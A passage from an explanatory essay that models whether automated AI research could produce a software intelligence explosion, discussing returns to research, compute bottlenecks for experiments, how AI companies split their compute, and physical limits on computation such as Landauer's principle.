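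This also affects how long a cap on training runs would stay effective. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train and governments limit runs to 10²⁴. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, developers could train the system within the limit after a little over six years. If efficiency doubles only every 13 months, it would take them almost 11 years. Barnett's catalogue suggests that researchers under a cap could still discover many new algorithms, but would benefit less from the ones that save the most compute in larger runs.

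## Whether software improvement can sustain itself with computing power held fixed

Suppose AI systems do all the research on better algorithms, and their developer gets no more chips. Each improvement lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This sustained acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. Most forecasts of it rely on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and others later applied to AI.

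### Building the model

In the simplest version of the model, algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to research labour, R, so twice as many researchers improve A twice as fast.

Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The model allows for this by raising the number of researchers, R, to a power λ, which is normally between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52.

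Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, and a second number, β, measures how quickly. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows the same group of researchers by 29%. With c as a constant, the two effects together give

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β.

If people do the research, a company with these values has to employ 78% more researchers each time A doubles to keep the growth rate steady.

AI researchers are different, because better algorithms increase their number. Let K be the physical compute that runs them. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many, so R is proportional to K × A. After absorbing the proportionality into c, the formula becomes

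growth rate of A = c × K^λ × A^(λ − β).

With K fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The condition for acceleration is usually written r = λ/β > 1, where r, the return to research, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example r is 1.2, so progress accelerates. Each doubling of A supplies 100% more researchers, and 78% more would be enough to keep growth steady.

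### An accelerating case and a fading one

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 93% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take 3.7 years. By then A is about a thousand times as high and progress is twice as fast. Infinitely many doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first, so A would become infinite after seven and a half years. A real machine can hold only finitely many programs, which makes this impossible, so r has to fall below 1 before then.

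If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The same ten doublings take about seven years, by which point progress is half as fast as at the start and continues to slow without ever stopping completely.

Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 therefore makes only a moderate difference in the first few years. Two cases with the same r can also differ in speed. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but all the doublings together would take 29 times as long as the first.

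### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody has observed AI systems doing all the research, so forecasters estimate r from the work of human researchers. If both the number of researchers and A have grown at steady rates, the extra researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If A doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2.

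Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly software efficiency doubles in several fields. The compute needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Rougher estimates put the halving time at four months for systems that play the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, they chose a doubling time of six months, which lies between two other estimates. One is eight months for training efficiency, which leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The other is 3.6 months for the cost of running a model, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They then compared the pace of improvement with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software probably improves fast enough for an explosion.

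Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4 and compares it with several other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision and language models in 2025. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimate largely on computer vision.

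| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

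Most central estimates of r are above 1, but they depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli uses the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.07 using the leading companies' staff and about 4.4 using the whole sector's. Neither count is clearly right, because the leading companies also use ideas from outside.

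The growth of A is just as uncertain. Researchers measured it while compute was growing, so it includes gains that only larger training runs can use. Cunningham and colleagues, using experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that pretraining improves 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Dividing these growth rates by the staff growth of leading companies gives an r of about 1.07 at the frontier and 0.47 at small scale. These figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly, but they show that an r above 1 in the historical data may not carry over to fixed hardware.

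Other omissions make r look lower than it is. Most estimates cover only pretraining, but Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single later improvement, such as a better prompting method, often raised performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. The model also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to more researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability contribute more to research than the model assumes.

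### How fast progress could become

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible. The authors include senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model doing a day's worth of human research produces roughly 500,000 tokens, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

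Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The value of λ in this calculation is doubtful. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, as if they never duplicated each other's work and even made each other more productive. With the same r but λ = 0.6, reaching ten times the speed would take about three years. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start the calculation from today's pace, although millions of automated researchers would probably speed up research as soon as they arrived.

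Forethought includes this initial jump. Its forecast begins when an AI developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and compute for AI research then stays constant. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The range draws partly on a survey of five researchers. When asked directly, they expected overall AI progress to become about five times as fast, which implies a tenfold speed-up in software if software accounts for half of progress. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, their answers implied a 28-fold increase.

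After the jump, progress accelerates or fades depending on r, which falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling. Forethought places the ceiling between a million and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency, and admits that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. It then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into a year | Chance of fitting into four months |
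|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| at least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Here "progress" includes past gains from growing compute as well as from software, so matching three years of total progress with software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement at its past rate.

The one-year results are weak evidence about whether software progress can sustain itself. If the pace of software progress jumped at the start and then stayed constant, six years of progress would fit into one year whenever the jump was at least sixfold. Forethought spreads the jump evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, so this would happen 60% of the time. The 20-fold jump needed for ten years of total progress would happen 17% of the time. Both figures are almost the same as in the full model, presumably because the accelerating and fading cases roughly cancel out.

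Feedback matters more in the fastest scenarios. At a constant pace, three years of progress would happen within four months only about 21% of the time, and ten years of progress never would. Someone could therefore doubt that r is above 1 and still expect a very fast first year. The 60% figure is doubtful if the initial jump is small, even if r is 1.2.

### When AI can do only part of the research

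Chan and colleagues' calculation and Forethought's main forecast both begin with AI systems doing all the research. Tadepalli models a period in which people still do some of it. In this model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and progress feeds back through capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

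If AI can do 90% of research tasks, the human researchers can all work on the remaining 10%, giving each of those tasks ten times as much human labour as before. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it can become at most ten times as productive, even with unlimited AI labour for the other tasks. Tadepalli assumes that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. That raises the limit to about 370 times, and it will rise further only if AI can do a larger share of the tasks.

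Greater capability isn't enough either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of 1,000 more. If its AI systems learn to do every task but become no more efficient, the company still has the labour of only 2,000 researchers, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires the returns to research to be above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

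Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07. The return for capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and no longer ones. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability.

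That figure is uncertain because the 60% estimate depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and because METR's tasks, unlike much of research, have clear goals and automatic scoring. The conclusion that capability is growing fast enough is more certain than the figure, since fitting all tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, only the efficiency return fell short. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations in which efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth in which it improved fastest.

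His figure for efficiency combines four estimates, one of which includes only gains that don't depend on scale, about 9% a year. Excluding that estimate would raise the return for efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower the return to 0.1. The dispute over scale-dependent algorithms could therefore determine whether software improvement can sustain itself. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If AI systems become better than people at choosing research directions, the model treats this only as higher efficiency on that one task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

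### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI already improves research enough to sustain acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is 1. Each doubling of efficiency therefore has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing, so each point gained on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

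Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from around that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of A would raise research effort by less than 50%, so the loop couldn't sustain acceleration by itself.

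The engineers' estimate is probably too high, partly because it covers only human tasks and research also needs compute. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Using Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models lowers it to about 8%, which is below the observed 9%.

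In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues also think AI hasn't yet made research productive enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

This result is compatible with an explosion after full automation. In the standard model, doubling A would then double research labour, because AI systems would supply all of it. Today, doubling A adds far less, because people still do part of the work. The 9% figure describes this weaker present-day loop, while most estimates of r describe what would happen once people were no longer needed.

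The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose half of a training run's compute goes to a process that AI can improve and the other half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for the first process to almost nothing, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI systems might rapidly get better at optimising code, which they can test automatically, without improving as fast at other work. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

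### What buying more chips changes

Developers will probably keep adding chips after they automate research. Eth and Davidson think this may make an explosion more likely, and it would if growth in computing power accelerated, for example because AI systems sped up chip production. But steady exponential growth in computing power doesn't change whether the software loop can accelerate by itself, because r depends only on λ and β.

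If K doubles every year in the fading case (λ = 0.4, β = 0.5), progress no longer fades, and A settles into doubling four times a year. Research labour is proportional to K × A, so it doubles five times a year. This would double the pace of research twice a year (5 × 0.4 = 2), but new ideas becoming harder to find would halve it twice (4 × 0.5 = 2), so the pace stays the same. Effective compute grows 32-fold a year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate doesn't increase.

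The acceleration toward that pace could look like a software intelligence explosion. If A starts by doubling only once a year, its growth rate will rise by roughly 20% in the next year and keep rising for many years before leveling off. An observer who saw progress accelerate would have to account for the new chips before concluding that r was above 1. If the developer then stopped adding chips, each doubling of A would again take 7% longer than the last.

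In the accelerating case, with λ = 0.6, new chips make every doubling arrive sooner, but progress would accelerate without them.

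## Whether experiments on limited computing power hold research back

The standard model of research counts only researchers, but AI research also depends on experiments. Nobody can reliably predict whether a new training method will beat the old one, so somebody has to test it, which takes chips. If a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its staff already have 500 worth running, adding a million automated researchers would mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

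They could also choose better experiments and waste fewer, which would speed up progress for a while. But once they could no longer improve their choices, progress would slow down, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while the number of experiments stayed the same. Tom Davidson considers this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, though he gives his reasons for doubting it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

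### The greatest possible speed-up

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine. Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, both as multiples of today's amounts. Total research effort F is then

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. (The 0.61 in Tadepalli's model is a different elasticity, between research tasks.) Today K and L are both 1, so F is 1.

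Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and only γ remains inside the brackets. The most that unlimited labour can achieve is therefore

greatest F = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)).

With equal weights, γ is 1/2 and the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That gives 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8.

| σ | F with 10 times the labour | F with 1,000 times the labour | F with unlimited labour |
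|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The value of σ makes little difference at first but a very large one later. The speed-up is smaller still if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, 16 times as much effort makes progress only 5.3 times as fast.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that a limit on speed also rules out lasting acceleration in almost every case. If F can't rise above a ceiling and ideas keep getting harder to find, growth must eventually slow. It could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, and then human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires, as usual, that the return to research, r, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, effort has no ceiling but grows only as L^(1−γ),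 so the condition becomes (1 − γ) × r > 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2.

### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. The more easily compute can replace labour, the more a company should respond by increasing its compute per employee. For a company that minimises its costs, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by σ%.

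The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu analysed them twice, first with raw compute as the input to research, then with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. As those models grow, experiments have to grow too to stay near the frontier.

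| Data | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two methods give opposite answers. The first implies that labour can easily replace compute and that an explosion is possible. The second gives a σ indistinguishable from zero (the model doesn't allow negative values), which implies that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

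Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, and the two methods interpret this differently. One uses the price of raw compute, which was getting cheaper, so it looks like companies were replacing labour with compute. The other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. By that measure, companies kept paying for experiments because they couldn't do without them.

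Whitfill and Wu don't think the data settle which method is right. They note that adding training compute to the first analysis changed its answer, which shouldn't have happened if that analysis was sound. The second analysis has a worse data problem, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Many of the wage figures are also guesses from job advertisements and similar sources.

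They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, while the other raw-compute estimates are above it. A value of 0.89 would put a ceiling on research effort, though with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's level.

### Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper experiments

Sceptics often take their estimates of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to five or six times. According to Forethought, economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply limits of between 2 and 100 times.

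Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research, partly because AI researchers can run smaller experiments and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, and a full test of each takes one day on all their chips. They could test every idea at a hundredth of the scale in one day, then spend ten days on full tests of the best ten, for a total of 11 days instead of 100. This works only if the small tests rank the ideas correctly, and they would have missed the Chinchilla correction, which makes little difference in small runs. Still, a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no computation to develop.

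Forethought also expects automated researchers to stop failing experiments earlier, design more informative ones and optimise every part of the training process. Davidson, who talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, therefore finds a limit below tenfold implausible. Automated researchers would also be smarter or faster, while economists' estimates of σ cover only the effect of adding workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best instead of its median.

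Companies could also reorganise their research. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to find methods that suit a new mix of labour and equipment. Fast automated researchers might adjust in days or weeks. They would also need only one way to improve AI without many large experiments, such as improving the harness, even if every other way were limited by compute.

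The most important reply for the mathematics is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. They can also run twice as many experiments if each one needs half as much compute as before. Doubling both inputs doubles F for any value of σ, so the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1.

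This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability. If a useful experiment always takes 1% of the compute in the company's largest training run, and that run keeps using the same chips, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments researchers can run. Forethought answers that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have made up for the shortage of experiments. Some of the measured algorithmic progress also came from the larger runs.

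Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't matter much in the early stages of an explosion. That is a little optimistic, because with 1,000 times the labour and equal weights, the formula gives a 10-fold increase in effort for a σ of 0.83, compared with 32-fold for a σ of 1. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

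In a later article, Forethought adds that on fixed compute, losing scale-dependent gains could halve r, which might be enough to prevent an explosion.

### Applying the formula far from today's conditions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to using the formula for conditions so unlike the present. In his example, a company has today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. The researcher could apply the formula with his own situation as the starting point, setting K and L to 1, and calculate that unlimited colleagues would speed up his work only a few times over. Real AI companies progress much faster than that.

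The limits in the table depend on labour and compute being about equally scarce today. This has some support, since companies pay top researchers enormous salaries and those researchers still ask for more chips. But since 2012, experiment compute has grown roughly 100-million-fold and research labour perhaps a few thousandfold. If σ is 0.8 and the weights are equal today, the formula implies that unlimited researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about a third. That is hard to believe, because few people worked on neural networks then.

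The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than raw compute, so counting those experiments instead avoids this problem. But it doesn't address another of Greenblatt's examples, which is that if a company whose staff thought a tenth as fast as OpenAI's would progress about a tenth as fast, it would be odd if staff who thought ten times as fast made little difference. Someone who believes that experiments limit the speed of progress has to say that the benefits of faster thinking happen to run out near the human level.

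Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, also think forecasters extrapolate too far from their models, but they worry about the opposite error, overestimating progress. In the standard model, infinitely many brilliant researchers would make infinite progress almost at once. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries can only come after others.

Ho and Whitfill then adjusted their own estimates of r for the cost of compute. If σ is 1 and companies divide their research budgets efficiently, γ equals the share that goes to compute, which they put at about two-thirds for OpenAI. That leaves a third of r, so their central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even the top of their range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. On these numbers software progress would probably fade,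 although research effort has no upper limit when σ is 1.

The adjustment assumes that the computing power needed for each experiment doesn't fall. If it falls as fast as the computing power needed to run automated researchers, the original estimates of r apply again. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can keep learning from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the computing power of a leading training run.

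### How companies divide their computing power

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final training of models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

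Besides experiments, the other 90% at OpenAI paid for generating training data and for training models that the company never released. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of operations than of spending.

These figures fit badly with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research takes a third as much compute as training. By Denain and Wu's count, everything other than the final runs cost more than nine times as much as those runs. The two differ presumably because the earlier figure counted many unreleased runs as training. The estimates of σ would stay the same if the true ratio were different but constant, but they could be far off if it changed over the decade.

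Giving up final training runs would do little to relieve a company's shortage of experiment compute. At OpenAI in 2024, it would have increased the budget for everything else by only about 11%. Serving customers uses far more compute than final training runs do. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and inference, so moving all of it to research would have given researchers a one-time doubling of their supply and left the company with no product to sell.

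Automated researchers also need chips. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI acknowledged that the figure doesn't directly measure research progress. But it does suggest that the company still finds extra labour valuable enough to give it chips that could have run experiments.

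OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used coding agents more. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how many of the extra experiments the agents made possible.

Events that same month are better evidence of how much researchers want chips. When OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, though the figures don't show how valuable those experiments were.

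### Experiments that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill think better experiments would now teach forecasters more than further analysis of old data. They suggest measuring how much of software progress comes from better training data, and testing whether algorithms that do well in small runs also do well in large ones. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials to measure σ.

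Patel and Han's experiments on data and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on scale are a start, but they used models far smaller than the leading ones, and only a few companies have enough chips to run such experiments at that size. METR's test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun limited the agents' total spending but didn't vary compute and labour separately, so it can't be used to estimate σ.

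A trial that assigned compute budgets at random would need enormous differences between them to distinguish values of σ. With equal weights, halving a team's compute cuts its research effort to 67% of the original if σ is 0.5, 71% if σ is 1 and 73% if σ is 2. Research output varies much too widely for a trial to detect such small differences. Cutting compute to a hundredth would leave 2%, 10% or 30% of the original effort, which a trial might well distinguish, and it would require no extra chips.

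The trial would also have to last long enough for the teams to adapt. Researchers who suddenly lost 99% of their compute would at first have projects that needed more than they had left, so σ would look lower than it is. Even a long trial with human researchers would measure only how well people can make up for missing experiments. Automated researchers that think faster or choose experiments better might manage with fewer.

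## Physical limits on computation and how far away they are

Even if a developer could buy as many chips as it wanted, physics would limit what they could do. Erasing information always produces at least some heat, a given amount of energy can drive only so many operations a second, a given space can hold only so much data, and no signal travels faster than light. Today's chips are a factor of millions or more away from most of these limits, but heat and wiring will probably constrain present designs much sooner.

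### The minimum heat for erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the minimum heat in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two dips, one for 0 and the other for 1. Suppose a computer has to set the bit to 1 whatever it was before. If the particle were known to be in the 0 dip, the computer could push it over the hump and get the energy back as it rolled down the other side.

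A computer normally applies the same push in both cases, so two different starting positions have to lead to one final position. Without friction this is impossible. The laws of motion also work backwards, and a single position would then have to lead to two. The information about where the particle started must therefore go into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. The smallest possible amount is

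heat per erased bit = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Landauer warned that his argument didn't guarantee that any device could reach this minimum.

Every operation that loses information must release a minimum amount of heat. The AND operation, for example, takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. A result of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

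Cooling a chip on Earth doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin, the erasure itself would take only a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator would then have to pump the heat up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would use 99 joules for each joule it removed, so the total would be the same as at 300 kelvin.

### How far present chips are from the minimum

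Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, so each operation uses up to about 0.7 trillionths of a joule. This is 250 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit, but each operation erases more than one bit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the number of bits erased from the inputs and outputs. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses about 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. By the same reasoning, a 16-bit operation erases about 20 bits, so the H100 uses about 12 million times the minimum energy.

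A conventional circuit erases far more than 20 bits, because most intermediate gates also discard information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) suggests that a 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800 transistors, and that about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch at once. If each of those 480 switches erases a bit, the H100 uses only about 500,000 times the minimum energy. Only circuits that erase fewer bits could provide the remaining factor of 24, the ratio of 480 bits to 20.

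If each floating-point operation erases 20 bits, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use at least 0.16 kilowatt-hours under Landauer's limit at room temperature, roughly enough to boil a kettle. On H100s at full speed, the same run uses about 2 million kilowatt-hours.

### Heat, wires and transistor size

Present chips can't get close to the Landauer minimum, partly because they have to be reliable. Random thermal motion sometimes leaves a bit in the wrong state. In Landauer's model, a switch that gives off energy E fails this way with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Keeping these failures to one a year would require each switch to use about 90 times the minimum energy. Landauer showed that other kinds of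 error would be more common, so the real requirement is higher.

Wires are a bigger problem. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the voltage. Smaller transistors don't reduce that energy much, because the charge a millimetre of wire holds at a given voltage has hardly changed as chips have shrunk. Using typical values from Ho and colleagues, charging one millimetre of wire to 0.65 volts takes about 40 quadrillionths of a joule, or 15 million times the Landauer minimum. Better insulation between wires could reduce this energy by a factor of four at most.

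Fetching data from memory takes even more energy. Reading a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic on it. A chip therefore has to use each number hundreds of times before fetching the next one, or most of its energy goes into moving data. Multiplying large matrices allows this, which is one reason it suits present chips well.

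Transistors can't shrink much further before they are only a few atoms wide. Each transistor on an H100 takes up an area about 100 nanometres across on average, or a few hundred atoms, and some of its internal layers are far thinner. Charge can leak through layers that thin even when the transistor is off. Ho and colleagues calculate that if every transistor on an H100 leaked at a typical published rate, the chip would lose 520 watts. Engineers have so far kept leakage under control. In the early 2000s, it was forecast to become the main use of power by the end of the decade, but a 2014 study put it at less than 2% of power use.

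Stacking transistors in layers would shorten the wires but make the heat harder to remove. An H100 already gives off almost 90 watts per square centimetre. A stack of 100 layers, each producing that much heat, would give off more heat per square centimetre than the surface of the Sun.

Ho and colleagues estimate that chips of the present type could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The estimate accounts for switching, wires and leakage. Their ranges for some inputs span a factor of 100, so the limit could easily be several times higher or lower. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 20 years.

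### Reversible computing

Landauer believed that useful computers couldn't avoid erasing information. A machine that never erased anything would have to keep a record of every intermediate result, and in a long program the record would fill its memory. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Charles Bennett (1973) showed how to clear the record without erasing information. The machine runs the program forwards and records enough to undo each step. It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Then it runs the program backwards, undoing each step and clearing the record. This leaves only the input and the answer, and takes roughly twice as many steps as the original program.

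The Landauer minimum is therefore a limit on erasing, not on computing. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) wrote that most initially plausible conjectures about physical limits had turned out to be wrong, including some of his own.

According to *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003), any deterministic program can run reversibly if it keeps a copy of its input. Cells come close to reversible computation when they copy DNA into RNA. Some critics have claimed that a machine could erase information without producing heat. Bennett replies that, in one of their designs, they overlooked a step where two branches of the program join. After that step, the machine has no record of which branch it took, so information has been lost.

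Reversible machines save energy by running slowly. In one common model, the heat per step is proportional to the speed, so it reaches zero only when the machine stops. A company that ran ten times as many reversible chips at a tenth of the speed would do the same total work with a tenth of the power, but each chain of reasoning would take ten times as long.

A reversible computer still erases information when it corrects an error, because it has to discard the wrong value. If it keeps taking in new data, it must also eventually overwrite old data, unless its memory keeps growing. Reversible computing does not ease the limits on speed, storage and signal delay. The 200-fold estimate for present chips excludes reversible computing because it would require a complete redesign.

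### Limits on speed, storage and distance

The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. To perform an operation, a computer has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

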